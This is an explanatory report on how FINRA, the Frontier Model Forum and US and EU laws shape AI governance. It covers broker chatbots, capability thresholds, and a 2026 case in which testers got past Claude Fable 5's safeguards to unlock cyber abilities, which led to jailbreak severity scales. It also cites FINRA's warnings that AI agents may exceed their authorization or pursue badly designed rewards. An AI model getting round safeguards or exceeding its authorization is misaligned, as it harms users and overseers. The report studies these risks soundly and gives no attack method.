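FINRA reminded members in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (June 2024) that its rules are "technology neutral". A duty that applies when an employee does something also applies when software does it, whether the firm built the software, bought it, or received it as a new feature in a product it already used. FINRA added that AI could affect "virtually every area" of a firm's obligations, depending on how the firm used it.

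Three sets of rules matter most:

- Supervision. Under Rule 3110, a firm must have a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" for its business, with written procedures and named people to carry them out.
- Communications with the public. Rule 2210 requires messages to be fair and balanced, and bans false, exaggerated or misleading claims. FINRA applies these standards to text from a person and text from a machine alike.
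- Record-keeping. FINRA's Rule 4511 and the SEC's own rules specify which records a broker must keep and for how long. Business communications fall under the SEC's rules, with a minimum of three years.

"Reasonably designed" is close to a principle. It doesn't specify how many chatbot conversations a firm must read each week or what error rate is too high, yet FINRA can punish a firm for failing to meet it. The firm has to guess what an examiner will later think reasonable, and its best protection is to record the reasons for its choices when it makes them.

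FINRA stated in the notice that it was creating no new requirements and no new interpretations of old ones. If the notice had added a duty, FINRA would have had to submit it to the SEC for review. Guidance is faster to issue, but an examiner who wants to cite a firm must still point to a breach of an existing rule.

### What FINRA added on generative AI and agents

FINRA's December 2025 oversight report has a separate chapter on generative AI that sorts firms' uses into 14 types, from translation to financial modeling. The most common is summarizing long documents and extracting facts from them. Most firms seem to have begun with internal work of this kind, where a mistake reaches an employee before it reaches a customer.

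FINRA suggests that firms have business and technical experts approve each use, test the model for accuracy, reliability and privacy, and keep monitoring it after launch. It also mentions logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was running when, and having people regularly check for errors and bias. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the report's AI chapter as a substantial expansion on the previous year's and the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents.

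FINRA warns that an AI agent may go beyond what its user authorized, expose sensitive data, lack knowledge of the industry, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct why it acted. It adds that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human approval, and how to track and restrict its actions.

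FINRA's guidance on AI is mildly worded. In 2024 it wrote that if a firm used generative AI to supervise its staff, its procedures "should address" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. In its 2026 report, the procedures "may consider" them. FINRA also tells readers in the report's introduction not to infer any requirements beyond existing rules. Law firms still advise clients to take the suggestions seriously. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) tells brokers that FINRA expects them to be increasingly vigilant and to adapt their written procedures where necessary. This advice makes sense, because a firm that ignored a published suggestion would find it harder to argue after an accident that its system had been reasonable.

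Around the same time, FINRA was reviewing its whole rulebook to remove unnecessary burdens. At its December 2025 meeting, the board approved proposals on electronic delivery and on protecting customers from financial exploitation (FINRA, 2025). At its first meeting of 2026, it approved five more, including ones on waiting periods for exams and electronic delivery of regulatory requests, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* (2026). Neither announcement highlighted AI.

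### A broker's chatbot, step by step

Suppose a broker with 200 representatives puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The chatbot comes from a vendor and runs on a general-purpose language model. The table covers the chatbot from preparation to a complaint. A "principal" is a manager who has qualified to supervise others.

| Step | Main rule | Who reviews it | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
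| The firm prepares the launch | Rule 3110 | The principal responsible for the chatbot | Written procedures, test results, vendor contract |
| The chatbot gives many customers the same prepared answer | Rule 2210 | A principal, before first use | The text, the approver's name, the date |
| The chatbot composes an answer for one customer | Rule 2210 for content, Rule 3110 for review | Reviewers named in the procedures, usually afterwards and on a sample | The conversation and proof of the review |
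| The chatbot recommends an investment | The SEC's Regulation Best Interest as well | As above, unless a representative takes over first | The conversation and the customer's financial details |
| A customer complains in the chat | Rule 3110 | The staff who handle complaints | The complaint and the firm's response |

During preparation, the firm has to decide which topics the chatbot may discuss. It might allow questions about fees and passwords and refer anything about buying or selling to a representative. It should also read the vendor's contract closely. FINRA recommends, for example, a clause that bars sensitive customer information from a vendor's open-source AI tool.

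Classifying the chatbot's messages is the difficult part. According to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025), they may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, each with its own review and storage duties. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which the firm can review after sending it. A message to more than 25 in that period is a retail communication, which a principal must generally approve before use.

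The line between correspondence and a retail communication was easy to apply to a letter, but a language model may answer the same question for 500 customers in 500 slightly different ways. The firm can check a sample if these answers count as 500 pieces of correspondence. If they count as one retail communication with trivial variations, a principal should have approved it first, which is impossible when the model has not yet written the answers. A cautious firm could avoid the problem by having the model choose from a set of approved answers, but it would lose most of what makes a language model useful.

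Suppose a customer asks about a bond fund and the chatbot replies that the fund "will return 8% a year". The reply breaks Rule 2210, because it promises a result that nobody can guarantee. The firm can't blame the vendor or the model. Whether the firm has also broken Rule 3110 depends on what it did beforehand. It has a decent case that its system was reasonable if it tested questions about returns, blocked most such answers and caught this one in its weekly sample, but no case if it launched the chatbot untested and read none of its replies.

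The firm must keep a record of the chatbot conversation. PlainStamp's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 24-09*, a template for telling customers about AI, cites Rule 4511 for this requirement. The oversight report only suggests logging model versions, but a firm without such a log may be unable to explain why its chatbot promised an 8% return one day and refused to discuss returns the next.

An examiner would probably start with the written procedures and the name of the responsible principal. She might then pick two or three weeks and ask for every conversation from those weeks, as well as the test results, the vendor contract, the complaints and the notes of the firm's reviewers. FINRA's Rule 8210 requires the firm to hand these over. If the procedures require a weekly sample of 100 conversations and the notes cover only 30, she has a finding however well the chatbot performs. If she also reads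 the conversations, she can discover that the weekly sample was too small to catch a common mistake, which she would miss by checking only the paperwork.

If the firm later lets the chatbot transfer money or place orders, the chatbot becomes an agent. A mistaken sale may cost the customer money within seconds, so it is no longer enough to review a sample afterwards, as the firm could when a misleading sentence could be corrected the next day. The firm would need limits on what the chatbot can do, human approval for larger transactions, and a log that connects each action to the customer's instruction. FINRA's chapter on agents suggests all three but sets no transaction size above which a person must approve.

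### Has FINRA punished anyone over generative AI?

FINRA's published statistics do not count AI cases separately, so they do not show whether generative AI has been central to any disciplinary case. Such a case might also be hard to identify, since the charge would probably be poor supervision, a misleading communication or missing records.

The oversight report gives indirect evidence of how far FINRA had enforced its rules on AI by the end of 2025. For most topics, FINRA lists findings from its recent examinations and enforcement work. The chapter on manipulative trading, for example, describes firms that set their surveillance thresholds badly or failed to review alerts on time. The chapter on generative AI has only suggestions and no findings. FINRA may have had cases under way that it could not discuss, but it had no AI failure that it was ready to present as a lesson to other firms.

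An earlier case about paid influencers suggests how FINRA might approach a case about a chatbot. In March 2024, FINRA fined the broker M1 Finance $850,000 over social media posts by influencers whom the firm had paid to attract customers. Some posts were exaggerated or misleading, and M1 had neither reviewed the posts before publication nor kept copies. FINRA held the firm responsible for the posts' content, even though its employees had not written them, and for the lack of supervision and missing records.

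## How the Frontier Model Forum writes common practice for AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published far more about AI than FINRA has, but it cannot punish anyone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, after showing what the FMF called "a demonstrated track record" of building safety measures into their development process. These six are still its only members.

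### Who runs the Forum and who can join

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that provides public benefits and does not lobby. It is organized under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the usual form for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its *Publications* page lists five written comments on US government proposals and requests for information, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. US law generally does not count either activity as lobbying.

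The Frontier Model Forum's operating board has one representative from each member, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, and at least four of the six work in policy or public affairs. The board has no outside directors, whereas FINRA's by-laws give public governors a majority. The Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" in its launch announcement, but neither the annual report nor the Forum's current description of its governance mentions one.

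Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. FINRA budgeted about 400 times as much for operating expenses in 2026. An organization as small as the Forum can bring experts together and edit what they produce, but most of the technical knowledge has to come from its members' staff.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, so a developer can qualify while somewhat behind the leaders. The Forum's *Membership* page also lists safety conditions. A firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have review processes that may delay or suspend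 a release. It must also support outside evaluations, take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

These are conditions for joining, and the page describes no later checks on members and no penalty for those that stop meeting the conditions. Unlike FINRA, the Forum cannot demand its members' records, and it has even less power over developers that never joined, such as xAI and the leading Chinese companies.

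### What the Forum produces

The public documents mainly concern frontier AI frameworks, the policies on dangerous capabilities and safeguards that Schuett and colleagues wanted the law to require. All six members have published a framework.

| Product | Content | Readers | Number by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue brief | Definitions, categories or early advice on one topic | Public | 18 |
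| Technical report | How members carry out one part of their frameworks | Public | 5 |
| Public comment | The Forum's response to a government draft or request | Public | 5 |
| Information-sharing agreement | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members | 1, signed in March 2025 |

Eight of the 18 issue briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. These words fairly describe the science, but they also make it harder to cite a brief as an established standard that a member has breached.

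The Forum's work on biology shows how a topic moves towards recommended practice. Experts from inside and outside the member firms met regularly to discuss how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. In December 2024 the Forum published a taxonomy of safety tests, sorted by method and subject. Developers need these categories to compare results, because "biosafety evaluation" can mean a multiple-choice exam on viruses or a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with an AI's help.

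In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results into three tiers for reporting, with some made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept inside the firm. A brief on thresholds in May described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. In July the Forum published a taxonomy of these safeguards. In July 2026 it published a brief on "emerging practices" for testing models in several languages, covering weapons and cyber risks.

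The Forum also helps pay for the tests. It supports and now manages the AI Safety Fund, which its founding members and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators can both use it, so a test supported by an industry grant may become evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

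Outsiders see only part of this process. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page explains that experts review everything on AI and cyberattacks before release, because a careless publication could help attackers. The precaution is sensible, but because of it readers cannot tell whether a passage is vague because the details are dangerous, because the members don't know them, or because the members disagree.

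### Where the thresholds stop being common

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes itself as "a survey of common risk taxonomies and thresholds". The Forum notes that its members' frameworks vary.

According to the Forum, most frameworks combine two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without more protection. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" marks how much risk may remain once that protection is in place. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of producing a pathogen, the model has crossed the enabling threshold. The developer then adds filters, tries to defeat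 them, and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

The remaining risk also depends on whether a developer measures its model against a fixed date, such as 2023, or against other tools and models people can already use. A fixed date gives a stable standard, but it may lead a careful firm to hold back abilities that anyone can get from a careless rival. Comparing with existing tools and models avoids this problem but creates another, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model may raise an amateur attacker's chance of success by up to 2% over what existing models already allow, ten releases in a row can raise it by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22) without any firm breaking its limit.

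In June 2025 the Forum's members differed on how far their risk assessments and safeguards should depend on what other developers had released. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before adding safeguards. Meta asked whether a model enabled any outcome that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similar system without comparable protection. It would have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The Forum recorded these positions, called the matter "an open question" and did not recommend an approach.

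The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) gets closer to a common rule. It reports an "emerging consensus" on two thresholds: when a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and when an AI system can carry out a whole attack without human help. But the Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so "developers must still exercise judgment" about how much help is too much.

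Members can set different thresholds that all fit the consensus. For example, a model might let an inexperienced criminal cripple a hospital's computers through known flaws but be unable to find new ones. It could well reach the "high" level in Microsoft's framework, which covers meaningful help to a low-to-medium skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks. It would probably not reach Amazon's threshold, which concerns helping a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. An outsider could not use the consensus to say that either firm had set its threshold in the wrong place.

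The Forum advises developers to combine several tests because no single result is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it says that the right combination "remains unclear". Its incomplete list of public benchmarks cited by members has nine entries, seven of which appear in only one member's documents. Scores on a shared benchmark may still be hard to compare because firms give their models different tools and instructions during a test. The answers may also have been in a model's training data. Simulated networks are more realistic, but they may have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

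The cyber report lists options for safeguards but "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques". The Forum took the same approach in earlier reports. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) offers "a snapshot of current practices", and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the range of protections that members use or are researching, and their known limitations.

None of this amounts to an operational rule, but the Forum has a good reason for holding back. As Schuett and colleagues argued, a detailed standard can lock in poor methods when nobody yet knows which methods work. A fixed list of tests from early 2025 would have become outdated. This argument is weaker for procedural duties, such as publishing the baseline a firm used or explaining why it decided an improvement was not "significant". The Forum could define these duties precisely without settling any scientific question.

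### When an outsider gets to check

Third-party assessment, a check of a firm's claims or systems by someone outside the firm, could make up for loose thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives it three functions:

- Confirmation. The assessor examines the developer's own work, by repeating tests, reviewing their design or checking whether the results support the firm's conclusion.
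- Robustness. The assessor uses methods of its own to look for dangers that the developer missed, or tries to defeat the safeguards.
- Supplementation. The assessor lends skills or staff that the developer lacks, for example in biology.

These functions give the public very different amounts of assurance. A biologist who helps a firm write its tests improves them but does not check the firm. An assessor doing confirmation may find that a test of "hacking ability" measures little more than skill at puzzles, but may miss a danger the firm never thought to test for. An assessor with its own methods can find such a danger if it has enough time and access.

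The Forum recommends that developers carry out outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes its guidance as current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards". It says these assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. The developer chooses who does the assessment, when, in what depth and for what purpose. It also controls access, and the Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets and model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, but it also lets a firm limit what a critical assessor can find.

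In one passage, the Forum extends open-ended assessment to "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams that built and tested the safeguards. These assessors may do excellent work, but they have the same employer as those teams. A firm could follow the Forum's advice closely without letting any outsider test its most dangerous model before release.

The Forum points out that few outside organizations can assess models securely, and that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Members could still agree on a minimum, such as having at least one outside assessor repeat the decisive tests for models near a threshold. The Forum says that replicating such borderline results is useful, but it doesn't ask members to commit to it.

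### What members tell one another

The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 goes further than the reports, because all the members signed it. Their experts and lawyers spent the previous year working out its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is still voluntary. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or planning for incidents. These limits help protect intellectual property and keep exchanges between competitors within antitrust law.

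In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that could come from a scientist or defender as easily as from an attacker. It considers some of this material too sensitive to publish. The unpublished documents may well be more specific than anything on its website, because their readers have to decide how models should answer actual questions.

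The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not published how many items members shared, how quickly, or whether all six contributed. One firm could be supplying nearly all of the items. The Forum could safely publish a count of the jailbreaks, though publishing the jailbreaks themselves would be dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) addresses what information governments should receive and distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage.

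The Forum asks lawmakers to define reportable incidents precisely, tie them to concrete thresholds or types of harm, and consult the firms that will have to report. It wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, and wants authorities to build the capacity to act on the reports they receive. It also asks that sharing information in a forum not trigger a duty to report, because firms would otherwise share less.

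Suppose a developer discovers that a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons failed for two hours, and finds no sign that anyone exploited it. Under the Forum's approach, this would probably be a near miss, better suited to voluntary sharing than to a formal report. Other developers could then check their own filters, but the government might never hear of the failure, or of ten similar ones at other firms. Aviation, which the Forum cites as a model, addresses this problem partly through a confidential channel for near misses that NASA, a public agency, runs for pilots and other staff. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, but by May it had tested its own channel only among its members.

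The Forum's request for precise definitions is reasonable, because a vague reporting duty would produce many useless reports. It is also convenient for the members, since a narrow duty would spare them work and embarrassment. The Forum asks the government for consistent definitions and concrete thresholds, yet its own reports leave "significant" undefined. This difference is partly justified, because a firm can face penalties for breaking a reporting law but none for departing from a Forum report.

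### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 4, 2026, Meserole (2026) told the House subcommittee that more powerful models required "trusted and credible channels" to pass information from industry to the public and policymakers. Eight days later, a dispute over one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The models were Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, DW reported. The order took effect immediately and applied inside and outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Free Press Journal attributes this wider shutdown to the order's immediate effect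 and to Anthropic's lack of a reliable way to apply the restriction.

Anthropic had said it constrained the new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. Anthropic and Amazon both had seats on the Forum's board and had signed its agreement on sharing this kind of finding. Neither they nor the government had an agreed scale for rating its severity.

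The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported. Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that exports of the models no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quoted the letter. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

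### Four scores and five bands

Anthropic proposed a common severity scale when it announced the model's return, and published a draft within days. It had worked on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a joint effort with other companies on cyber defense. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss the risk of a jailbreak "in consistent terms". An assessor gives each jailbreak four scores:

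- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth: for how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work? A jailbreak that works for only one software vulnerability scores 0.
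- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique? One that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, can score 0.

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level output but works only for someone with unusual patience and experience in prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

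The assessor adds up the scores and uses the total to place the jailbreak in one of five bands on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each band should represent a danger several times greater than the one below it. If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

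Adding the four scores can produce a misleading ranking. Suppose each runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability, but works for only one narrow task, takes some skill and is hard to find, might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A jailbreak that is moderate in all four respects would score 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The second ranks higher, though the first may be the one that leads to a disaster.

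Anthropic treats the calculated band as a minimum, which assessors may use their judgment to raise but not lower. They might raise it when a jailbreak has revealed a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software, when the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another. A developer under commercial pressure therefore cannot calculate "high" and then lower the rating to "medium", but it can still reach "medium" by giving lower scores in the first place.

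The floor also applies only to one assessment at one time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbreak gets a model to do the same thing today, the capability gain is 0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. The rating therefore falls to CJS-0.

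This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today would hinder defenders without protecting anyone. But it brings back the problem of risk creep. If a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, an attacker gains less by breaking into a well-protected one, so the same jailbreak may get a lower rating. Because each rating measures the danger a jailbreak adds at the time, the total danger could rise a lot while ratings stay low.

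### The Forum's version, and whether assessors agree

By November 10, 2026, the Forum had released Version 1.0 of its own scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compared it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, keeps the structure of Anthropic's four scores and renames three.

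| Feature | Anthropic's draft, early July 2026 | The Forum's Version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities for the attacker | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort needed to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Result | Sum of scores, placed in five bands | Combined scores in a tiered method |
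| Contributors | Anthropic and partners, with government feedback | Security experts from member firms |
| Comments | Open, with no stated deadline | Open until December 21, 2026 |

The largest change is who backs the scale. Anthropic had just lost 19 days of sales, so it had an obvious interest in how people measured jailbreaks, and a government might have dismissed its draft for that reason. Version 1.0 comes from a body that includes Anthropic's main competitors. Amazon, whose testers had helped find the problem in Fable 5, contributed to it and praised it in the announcement, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement has no statement from Meta. The four months between the two versions are short compared with FINRA's rulemaking.

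The announcement does not mention the draft's rule against lowering a rating. That rule matters more in a shared scale than in a company's own scale, because it limits what a member can do with an unwelcome result.

The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. It says openly that it will do both. The first test could look like this. Two assessors independently sort the same 100 jailbreaks into low, medium and high, and agree on 60 of them. That sounds respectable, but if each puts half in low, 30% in medium and 20% in high, they would agree on 38 by chance alone (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

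(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.60 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.35.

The two assessors' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. A government that based an export order on one assessor's rating could easily have received a different rating from the other.

Capability gain is the score in the draft most likely to cause trouble. Assessors setting it must know what every other available tool can do, which changes from month to month. A score of 0 also ends the assessment. Suppose a developer argues that public models can already do everything the jailbreak allows, while a government agency believes the jailbreak helps experts. The developer would rate it CJS-0, and the agency might rate it "high" or "critical". Both could apply the scale honestly and still disagree about as much as they would have without it, though they would at least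 know which comparison of tools to run next.

After two decades of CVSS use, trained people still often give the same software flaw different scores. Security teams have also found that severity alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* therefore also compares Anthropic's draft with two newer systems: EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps organizations decide how quickly to act. Analysts can check such estimates for software flaws against records of real attacks, but comparable records for jailbreaks are scarce, and developers hold much of what exists.

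It also matters who takes part in the test, because security experts at six similar companies may agree with one another and still disagree with outside researchers or a government. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them, but contest how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for updating safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared scale could help such researchers argue about severity on a firmer basis, but it gives them no control over the timetable, because the Forum cannot make a member fix even a critical jailbreak by a certain date. The Forum plans to review the public comments "in consultation with our members" and incorporate what it considers relevant, so the companies whose failures will be rated on the scale also have a say in how it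 changes.

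## How voluntary documents gain legal force

A prosecutor, judge or examiner may hold a firm to a voluntary document even if its authors had no power to enforce it. This can happen when a statute refers to industry practice, when a regulator accepts the document as proof of compliance, or when the firm has bound itself by publicly promising to follow it.

### State laws that refer to best practice

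California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. Both laws cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". SB 53 made this voluntary practice a legal requirement for all large developers.

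SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating them. Neither law defines best practices or names a body whose documents count as best practices.

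The developer therefore decides first. The state's attorney general can disagree and sue, and a judge then makes the final decision. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the Act, and could probably use them to specify which documents count. California has no equivalent. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators dropped two provisions to address opponents' concerns. One would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and the other would have required independent audits from 2030.

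| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who can write further rules | Office of Emergency Services, on accepting federal incident-reporting rules | An office in the Department of Financial Services, on the whole Act |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

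The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California penalty. For the smallest company the law covers, the penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A developer could copy the Frontier Model Forum's two cyber thresholds into its framework, and the law would then require it to apply them. It could instead write that it had considered the thresholds, found them too vague and preferred its own. Either statement would probably satisfy the duty to describe an approach. The laws punish a developer for breaking its own framework but set no minimum for what the framework must promise, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to keep the framework vague. The developer can also weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

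Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures taken from the industry's own commitments. The advocacy group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which required "reasonable" safety protocols. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that repealed that text and brought the Act closer to California's SB 53, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended Act contains no general duty to be reasonable.

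### Harmonized standards in the EU

The EU gives certain private standards a much more definite effect. A harmonized standard is one that a recognized European standards organization writes at the European Commission's request. If the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 of the AI Act gives firms that follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities "to disprove conformity".

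The Act treats scoring loan applicants as a high-risk use. If a standard exists, a company that sells banks a model for this purpose can show that it followed each clause, and an annex maps those clauses to the Act's requirements. The company may use another method, but then it has to argue from the Act's general wording that its data and tests are good enough, as it would if there were no standard.

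A committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, set it up in 2021. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

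The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended one. By that October, the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The draft standard on risk management only went out to national members for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

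EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its work. The seller of the loan model can use it to support a claim of good quality management, but not a claim that its data are sound or its scores accurate. The seller also cannot rely on a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because the Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new standard.

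To save time, CEN and CENELEC have let some drafts skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. A firm could therefore gain the presumption of conformity by following a text whose faults reviewers had already pointed out. The main protection against this is the Commission's review before citation.

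The technical committee's delay in finishing the standards also changed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment dated July 8, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. The missing standards were one of the stated reasons for the postponement.

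Outsiders have trouble following that work. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) records the campaign group's complaint that the standards bodies publish neither minutes nor lists of participants. Transparency matters more here because company employees are so prominent on these committees. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on November 27, 2026, to make the process more transparent.

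In an earlier reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". This goes further than the FAQ, which allows authorities to prove non-compliance. If national inspectors act on the stronger wording, they will not challenge a deficient product that meets a weak standard.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

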